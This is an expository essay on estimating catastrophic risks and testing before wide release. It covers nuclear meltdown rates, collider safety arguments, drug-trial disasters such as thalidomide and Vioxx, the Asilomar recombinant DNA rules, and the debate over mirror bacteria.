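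American reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. If the true rate was one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was 2%. At one per 4,000, the upper end of the study's range, it was about 10%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a Los Alamos analysis, judged the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release of that size. One accident is a weak test, because it is consistent with a very wide range of rates.

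### Counting meltdowns since then

Reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which is long enough for a better test of the study's estimate. At the study's rate, there should have been about one meltdown. The actual number depends on which accidents you count.

Almost everyone includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so these three accidents destroyed five reactor cores. One could argue for leaving out Chernobyl, because Rasmussen's team studied only reactors cooled by ordinary water and built to American designs, and the Soviet reactor was of a very different type. One could also argue for adding smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. These reactors were also of types the team did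 not study, and two were prototypes.

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three major accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times higher |
| Reactor cores that melted in them | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times higher |
| The same, plus four smaller fuel melts | 9 | 1 in 2,200 | 9 times higher |
| Cores in ordinary-water reactors only (about 15,000 reactor-years) | 4 | 1 in 3,750 | 5 times higher |

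All these rates are above the prediction, and some are within or very close to the factor of 5 that Rasmussen's team allowed. The record is also less conclusive than the table makes it look. Even if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be an 8% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of five or more would be only 0.4%, but that figure would apply only if the five melted cores had been independent events.

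The three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators, so three reactors melted within days. Someone estimating the chance that a particular reactor will melt should still count three, because the study's figure was per reactor, but someone estimating how often nuclear disasters will happen, or judging how much evidence the record contains, should count one.

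The prediction was probably too low by a factor of a few. That is a respectable result for a model made before any relevant accident had happened, and far better than the older guess of 1 in a million. The reviewers were also right about the model's weaknesses, since Fukushima combined an earthquake with a common-cause failure.

A single worldwide average hides differences between countries and over time. The United States has had no meltdown since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years, and its stations changed their equipment and training because of the 1979 accident. Modellers have also kept finding new ways that reactors can fail. In a 1990 study of five stations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described pump-seal failures and links between systems that engineers had hardly recognised in 1975. It advised caution about any predicted meltdown rate below 1 in 100,000.

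Today's models are much bigger, and Epstein, a practitioner, writes in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* that they have become too large for anyone to review. He thinks the main benefit comes from building the model, because the work forces engineers to question how their station might fail, and that organisations lose this benefit when they care only about the final number. This is consistent with WASH-1400, whose list of causes proved more useful than its total risk estimate.

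### When every part works

Fault trees deal with failures, but some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999, and investigators concluded that the likely cause was a false landing signal. The legs jolted the ground-detecting sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated the brief signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. In this account, the sensors responded normally to a jolt and the software followed its instructions.

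Nancy Leveson, who also wrote about boilers and the Therac-25, argues from such cases that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She instead treats safety as a matter of control. In Dobbe's summary of the theory, whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result, and a model of what is going on. Accidents often happen because that model is wrong, as when the lander's software in effect represented the craft as already on the ground.

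Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first agree on the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, including managers and regulators as well as machines, and what feedback each controller gets. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what might lead a controller to make each mistake.

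One example is the lander's command to shut down its engines. If the command never comes, the craft may tip over after landing, and if it comes too early, the craft falls. The analysts would then look for what could make the software issue it early, such as a false signal from the leg sensors. They could require the software to ignore those sensors until the craft is close to the ground.

A good fault tree could have included the same mistake, if someone had thought of it. STPA makes that more likely because analysts using it look at commands and information as well as broken parts. But it still relies on their imagination, and it doesn't produce a probability. A station manager with money for one improvement may need to know which of two dangers is greater, and a list of unsafe commands won't show that. It makes sense to use STPA to look for ways harm could happen, and to add probabilities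 where data support them.

### Igniting the atmosphere

When the feared event is a new physical process, there are no records of failed parts, so the only assurance of safety is a theoretical argument that the event can't happen.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to start more, fusion could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

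Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as possible, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

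The physicists did not know the true reaction rate, so they used the worst one they could justify, and their conclusion still held. This is a good way to handle unknown quantities, but it helps only with processes the calculation includes.

Eight years later, Los Alamos left a reaction out of its predictions for a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to turn into tritium, which fuses easily, and lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, and the extra tritium this made added most of the unexpected power. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat,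 and one of the boat's crew died.

The designers had predicted 4 to 8 million tons, so the result was nearly twice their upper limit. Their arithmetic was fine, but their range covered only uncertainty about the reactions they had included, and they had dismissed one that mattered. Many of them worked at the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, and Nielsen is glad that they were wrong about lithium rather than the atmosphere.

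### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a scientist shows that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the scientist's argument is sound. To find the overall chance, let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is flawed, so the two probabilities add up:

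P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. If P(X|A) means the chance of X given A, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000)

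The first part is about one in a billion and the second is one in ten million. The total is therefore about one in ten million, or 100 times the scientist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

If the scientist refined the original calculation until the answwas one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in ten million. A second argument for the same conclusion can lower the total much more. If each of the two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and they are fully independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total falls back to about one in a billion.

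Two safety arguments can share a weakness, though, just as two pumps can. If a tenth of the flaws would ruin both arguments, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000. The total is then about 1 in 90 million. It is therefore worth checking what could make both arguments fail together.

One objection is that an unknown flaw might make the catastrophe less likely instead of more. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the stated chance is already close to zero, it has almost no room to fall. A more serious objection is that the formula could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for the pencil, but it means that the formula is useful only when someone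 can describe a plausible way for the action to cause the harm.

### Where the numbers could come from

The formula is simple algebra and hard to dispute, but the two new inputs are much more doubtful. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values for them are rarely available.

One suggested way to estimate the chance of a flaw is to look at how often scientists make mistakes. Journals formally retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time, even though the calculation is simple and a life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained an error.

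These figures don't measure the error rate for safety arguments. That rate could be lower, since most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, and physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth presumably take more care than the average author. But papers are retracted only when someone notices the flaw, so the rate of serious errors could also be higher. Given these figures, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable starting estimate, but 1 in a billion is absurdly low.

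It also helps to ask separately whether the theory, the model and the calculation are right. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His answer was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. Castle Bravo's designers had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program produced results in imperial units and another treated them as metric. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 3 in 1,000.

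The chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is harder to justify, because we have no collection of failed safety arguments from which to count disasters, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. One approach is to ask how likely the harm would seem from everything else people know if the argument had never existed. Experts will give different answers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares the warnings before the *Challenger* launch with warnings about AI, argues that imprecise and contested expert probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also a choice.

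Using a range at least shows how much the estimate depends on these judgements. In the example above, if the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe is between about 1 in 900 million and 1 in 100,000. If the experiment would be unacceptable at the higher figure, the people in charge know which number they need to debate.

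Analysts can reduce the chance of a flaw in several ways. A model that predicts rare disasters often predicts smaller, more common accidents too, and they can check those predictions. Other people can repeat the calculation without seeing the first one. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that it is real, with several rounds of criticism between them.

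### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that they might destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision might create a small black hole that would consume the planet, or a lump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

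The main evidence against these dangers from colliders comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of them have far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, they should have destroyed the Moon long ago.

This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies on at high speed and may pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow enough to stay on Earth. Physicists reviewing RHIC therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strange matter from those collisions would slow down, eventually end up inside new stars and make them explode. The physicists used the number of exploding stars astronomers see to calculate that the chance of disaster was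 below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

That argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the LHC would not create dangerous black holes. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then get stuck in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. Third, even if both points were wrong, some black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. Any that grew faster would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars,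 which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole, but astronomers can see old stars of these kinds.

The physicists did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford, and correctly objects that the chance of the estimate being wrong is far larger. A number that small means only that the physicists see no way for the disaster to happen if they are right.

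Ord and colleagues argued that the safety case was not yet enough to justify running the LHC. Destroying the Earth would have killed the roughly 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

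This seems too pessimistic about black holes. A flaw would matter only if all three layers failed and the collider could make black holes, which the established theories of physics do not predict, so a chance well below 0.15% is easy to defend. But Ord and colleagues were right that somebody should have made that argument openly, and that people other than the physicists who wanted to run the collider should also have judged it.

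### Only survivors can look back

The cosmic-ray argument has another weakness. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can't treat the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence of safety.

Imagine 1,000 planets in a universe where cosmic rays are harmless. Physicists on all 1,000 look back and see a safe past. Now imagine a universe where cosmic rays have destroyed 999 of the 1,000 planets. The physicists on the last planet also see a safe past. Physicists therefore can't use their planet's safe past to work out which of the two universes they live in.

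Some philosophers think this goes too far. John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Being alive is likewise much more probable in the harmless universe, so it should count as some evidence that we live in that one. Philosophers still disagree about how to weigh one's own existence as evidence, and it would be better if a safety case did not depend on the answer.

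An argument for safety often doesn't have to rely on our own survival. People could still be here if strange matter had destroyed a distant star, so the survival of other stars is ordinary evidence. This is one reason white dwarfs are so useful in arguing that black holes are not a danger. The same reasoning does not work for a change in empty space that spreads at the speed of light, because no one could see it coming, and every star in view would look normal until it arrived.

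Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to reach them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that the catastrophes are rare. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

RHIC had by then been running for five years on a safety case with a gap that its reviewers had missed. Filling the gap did not reveal a danger, and the new limit was lower than the old one. But the new limit rests on an estimate of when planets formed and on disputed reasoning about observers, and either could be wrong.

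## Testing on a small scale before wide release

A risk model can leave out a crucial reaction, as happened before Castle Bravo, but a small test can reveal dangers that nobody thought to include in the model. Drug companies rely heavily on such tests because a molecule's structure isn't enough to predict everything it will do in a human body.

However, a small test shows only what happened to its participants while it ran. When a drug goes on general sale, far more people take it, so rare harms appear. Some of the new users are pregnant, or are older or sicker than the people in the test. Some may also take the drug for longer than any trial lasted.

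### The stages of drug testing

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals, usually a rodent and one other species. Researchers look for the highest dose that does the animals no harm and start people on a small fraction of it. Trials in people have three phases before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug, and monitoring continues after that. The third column of the table shows how common a harm must be to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, calculated with the rule of three.

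| Stage | Typical number of people | Harm likely to appear at least once | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | 1 in 7 to 1 in 33 | Find a dose people can tolerate |
| Phase 2 | 100 to 300 patients | 1 in 33 to 1 in 100 | See whether the drug seems to work, and find common side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment |
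| After approval | 10,000 to many millions | 1 in 3,300 or rarer | Find rare and delayed harms |

Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is only a 26% chance of seeing even one case. If 2 million people take it after approval, about 200 will lose their livers.

After approval, regulators rely partly on doctors to report suspected side effects. If a drug causes an illness that is already common, the illness is harder to trace to the drug, as with lung cancer and asbestos.

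### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It promoted the drug as exceptionally safe, partly because rodents survived very large doses, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in babies. The company withdrew it in West Germany that November. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

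If a woman took thalidomide between roughly the 20th and 36th days after conception, the chance of damage to the baby was between 20% and 50%, by later estimates. Even at 20%, ten such pregnancies would have had an 89% chance of producing at least one affected baby, while a trial on 10,000 people who were not pregnant would not have revealed this harm.

Nobody could now justify giving an untested drug to pregnant women to learn its effects, so companies use pregnant animals. The choice of species matters because rats and mice mostly resist thalidomide's effect on the limbs, though researchers soon reproduced it in rabbits. Companies now usually test drugs on both pregnant rodents and pregnant rabbits.

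The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American manufacturer for better evidence, partly because she was concerned by a British report of nerve damage in adults. But the manufacturer had already given 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called a trial. The doctors gave the tablets to about 20,000 patients, often without keeping proper records, and the FDA counted 17 affected births. Doctors learned very little from this trial, though it exposed as many people as a small product launch.

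Until October 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. That month, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made companies wait for approval and prove in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. Companies also had to get consent from people in trials and report side effects. The effectiveness requirement improved safety indirectly, because proving that a drug works takes a larger and more careful trial, in which side effects are easier to see. It would not by itself have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep.

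### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2006, researchers at a private unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave it to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. Monkeys had received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without obvious harm. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

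About an hour later the men developed headaches, pain and fever. Within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs, because their immune systems had released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. All of them survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

Scientists later found a likely reason the monkeys had been a poor guide. The antibody acts on a receptor that certain human T cells carry but the equivalent cells in those monkeys lack. Dividing the dose by 500 can allow for people being more sensitive than monkeys to the same reaction, but these monkeys could not have the reaction at all.

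The researchers also dosed the men only ten minutes apart. If they had treated one man and waited a day, they would have hurt one person instead of six. A British government inquiry recommended testing high-risk drugs this way. It also advised basing the first dose on an estimate of the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, as well as on what animals could survive. A Russian company later resumed trials of the same antibody at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and the volunteers did not have the same reaction.

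### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It did less damage to the stomach than older painkillers. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which had not shown a higher rate of heart attacks.

A larger trial called VIGOR, reported in 2000, gave about 4,000 arthritis patients rofecoxib and another 4,000 an older painkiller, naproxen, typically for nine months. There were 20 heart attacks among those on rofecoxib and 4 among those on naproxen, although the published paper left out three of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. VIGOR could not test this explanation because it had no placebo group.

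The danger of rofecoxib became clear in a trial that Merck had begun to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. About 2,600 people took rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Of those on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people, so the drug caused about one extra event a year for every 140 users. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

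A one-in-140 harm is not very rare, but this one was hard to detect because heart attacks also happen without the drug. At those rates, if 1,000 people took rofecoxib for three months and another 1,000 took a placebo, there would be about four events in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The early trials of rofecoxib were individually too small to reveal the danger, but someone could have combined them four years before the drug left the market. When Peter Jüni and colleagues did this in 2004, they found that the trials completed by the end of 2000 had included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. On that evidence, rofecoxib already appeared to double the risk of heart attack.

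### Why genetic engineers paused

A drug trial with 20 volunteers exposes 20 people, but an experiment on bacteria may not stay small. If one bacterium escaped and its population doubled daily, there would be about a billion bacteria after 30 days. *Trust in Science*, an essay on bans in genetics, points out that this makes it hard to separate research on microbes from releasing them.

In 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about work that Paul Berg was planning at Stanford with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022) that Pollack feared viral DNA placed in the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might give people cancer. Berg could not be sure that it wouldn't, so he postponed the experiment.

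Laboratories were not ready for this kind of work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes scientists handling viruses on open tables and sucking up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged glass tubes. Many came from chemistry or genetics and had little training with germs. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the dispute that followed.

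By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had used recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources, to put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974, a committee of eleven scientists under Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The committee also asked them to put off joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and asked NIH to fund experiments to measure it.

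Some scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting at which Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would take money from cancer research and delay its results. He said that scientists ought to accept some risk.

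### Matching containment to risk at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. One of them, Philippe Kourilsky, later said the central difficulty was how to find out the real danger without experimenting and so taking at least a small risk.

The scientists decided to resume most experiments behind barriers that grew stronger with the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg and the other organisers wrote, set out four levels and a list of experiments to leave for later:

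| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | DNA from most cold-blooded animals | No sucking up liquids by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals or animal viruses | Gloves, inward airflow, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
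| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, and bacteria tested to confirm that they cannot spread |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from highly dangerous germs; genes for toxins | Postpone the experiment |

The scientists ranked DNA from mammals as riskier than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They had little evidence for the absolute size of any of these risks. In the rules that followed, the NIH conceded that without firm data the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on" (quoted in The Harvard Crimson, 1976). But a rough ranking was enough to decide where to put the strongest barriers. The statement recommended starting with strict rules and changing them as people learned more.

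The bacteria themselves provided one of the barriers. Scientists could disable a strain so that it needed nutrients found only in the laboratory and died in sunlight or bile. For some experiments, NIH required strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria, so roughly 10,000 would still survive if someone spilled all of it. This is a good reason to treat large cultures as riskier and to keep physical barriers as well. A physical and a biological barrier were also less likely to fail together than two barriers of the same kind, since a broken flask does not give a disabled bacterium the nutrients it lacks.

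Fredrickson records four or five hands raised against in the final vote, including those of Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause. Cohen objected that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

### Testing the feared harm

NIH issued detailed rules in June 1976 and then had to find out whether they were necessary. Two of its virologists, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, led a test of Pollack's fear. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents, but is not known to harm people. Their team put its DNA into disabled *E. coli*, then gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection. If viral DNA could escape from the bacteria and start an infection, the mice would develop antibodies against polyoma.

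The team published its first results in 1979. The living bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the injected material without living bacteria did infect them when it carried two complete copies of the viral DNA joined end to end. Splicing a single copy into other DNA breaks the virus's circular set of genes, but two joined copies contain an unbroken set that a mouse cell can release. Even this material was far less infectious than the virus itself.

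The experiments took place in laboratories designed to contain the deadliest germs. Time's *DOOMSDAY* described a white trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus, where scientists would reach into sealed cabinets through gloves. Such laboratories took time to prepare, and Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

NIH loosened its rules substantially for the first time in December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared. It lowered many containment levels and exempted some experiments altogether. Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded in June 1977 that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that spliced DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that after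 the 1978 changes NIH revised the rules about every three months. By that time scientists had made millions of spliced organisms over ten years without demonstrating any actual hazard.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that the pause and the rules set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the main fault in the 1976 rules was the lack of a clear procedure for changing them. Such a procedure is useful to anyone who sets strict rules early because they expect to learn more.

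### Why it worked, and what critics say it missed

The E. coli strain K-12, which came from a patient in the 1920s, was a convenient host for genetic engineering. Laboratories around the world had used it for decades, so genetic engineers already had an operating record for the host, even though the spliced genes were new. They could also weaken the strain further and still do useful science.

NIH also had unusual power over the researchers because it funded most of them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission. NIH restricted his grants for three years. Private companies could follow the rules voluntarily, but Congress never passed a law requiring it.

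The scientists may also have been lucky that the hazard was small. Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar by the fact that no harm followed, and Walters points out that in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the danger.

The historian Susan Wright makes a more serious criticism of the testing. She found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists discussed which bacteria to use in the polyoma test. As Grist recounts, some of them admitted that a tougher, more infectious strain made better scientific sense, but worried that bad results would bring political trouble. One called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to Wright, some of the test animals developed tumours anyway, and officials presented the results as more reassuring than they were.

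The team reported the infections in *Science*, so Grist goes too far in saying that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. Testing a weakened strain was also reasonable for deciding how to regulate experiments on weakened strains, but it could not show that gene splicing was safe in every kind of microbe. People who later cited it that way ignored the difference between the test conditions and those of wider use.

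Critics also objected to who made the decisions. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the debate in Boston, notes that participants at the conference discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the work. The organisers concentrated on accidents and largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes.

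In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month halt to the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board that included a nurse, a social worker and a heating-oil dealer. None of the members knew anything about the subject beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules, with a few extra restrictions. Because the members had no research of their own to protect, their agreement with the scientists is some evidence that the rules were sensible.

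### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life by small steps, but scientists could eventually build one in a laboratory.

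In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror life. According to Think Global Health, some of them had spent years working towards it. The group also included Kevin Esvelt and George Church, who worked on gene drives. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins are hard for cells to break down and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually kills them. If it failed to respond to mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host. Many animals and plants might have the same weakness.

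Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many predators might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would not need any special ability to cause disease. James Smith, one of the 38, told 80,000 Hours that they would only have to grow to do harm.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. This would probably slow the growth of many mirror bacteria. But Adamala and colleagues reply that *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and that these are common enough in many environments, including inside animals. Engineers could also modify mirror bacteria to eat ordinary sugar. Adamala and colleagues admit that their analysis is uncertain, and nobody knows how well a mirror bacterium would compete in real soil or a real gut.

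Adamala and colleagues reject the idea of making a weakened mirror bacterium and studying it under strict containment, as genetic engineers did with *E. coli*. Laboratories have accidents, and a strain that depends on an artificial nutrient could evolve to do without it. Even if the first strain never escaped, other people could copy the method and leave out the safeguards. Genetic engineers in 1975 had decades of experience with the K-12 strain, but there is no existing mirror bacterium to learn from. The first test could be a critical try, because if a mirror bacterium spread through the world's soils and oceans, nobody could remove it or produce enough mirror antibiotics to protect wild plants and animals.

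Scientists can still test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and seeing how the cells respond. A strong response would be good news for people, though it would be little evidence about insects or wheat. A weak response would strengthen the warning without anyone having to build the organism. This resembles the polyoma test, in which researchers studied a frightening possibility with a virus not known to harm people.

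Adamala and colleagues recommend banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria, along with any attempt to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would allow work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines, and most research on ordinary synthetic cells. They argue that the bans would sacrifice little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

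In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists disagreed more about earlier steps, especially building a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror medicines more cheaply, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that year against stopping research on mirror molecules, since a set of molecules is very far from a living organism.

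The dispute continued in 2026. In June, scientists were still campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). John Glass, a synthetic biologist and another of the 38, had said that almost everyone agreed mirror life was a very bad idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that preventing it was proving difficult. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) said it might be possible to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Smith cites estimates that doing so would cost $500 million to $1 billion from today's starting point. A ban is easier to enforce now because few organisations could afford to break it, but each useful advance in making mirror molecules may bring the price down.

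## Deciding how much to learn before release

A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, but most decisions about new technology are harder. Delaying a release to study the technology also delays its benefits, and people may learn some of what they want to know only by using it.
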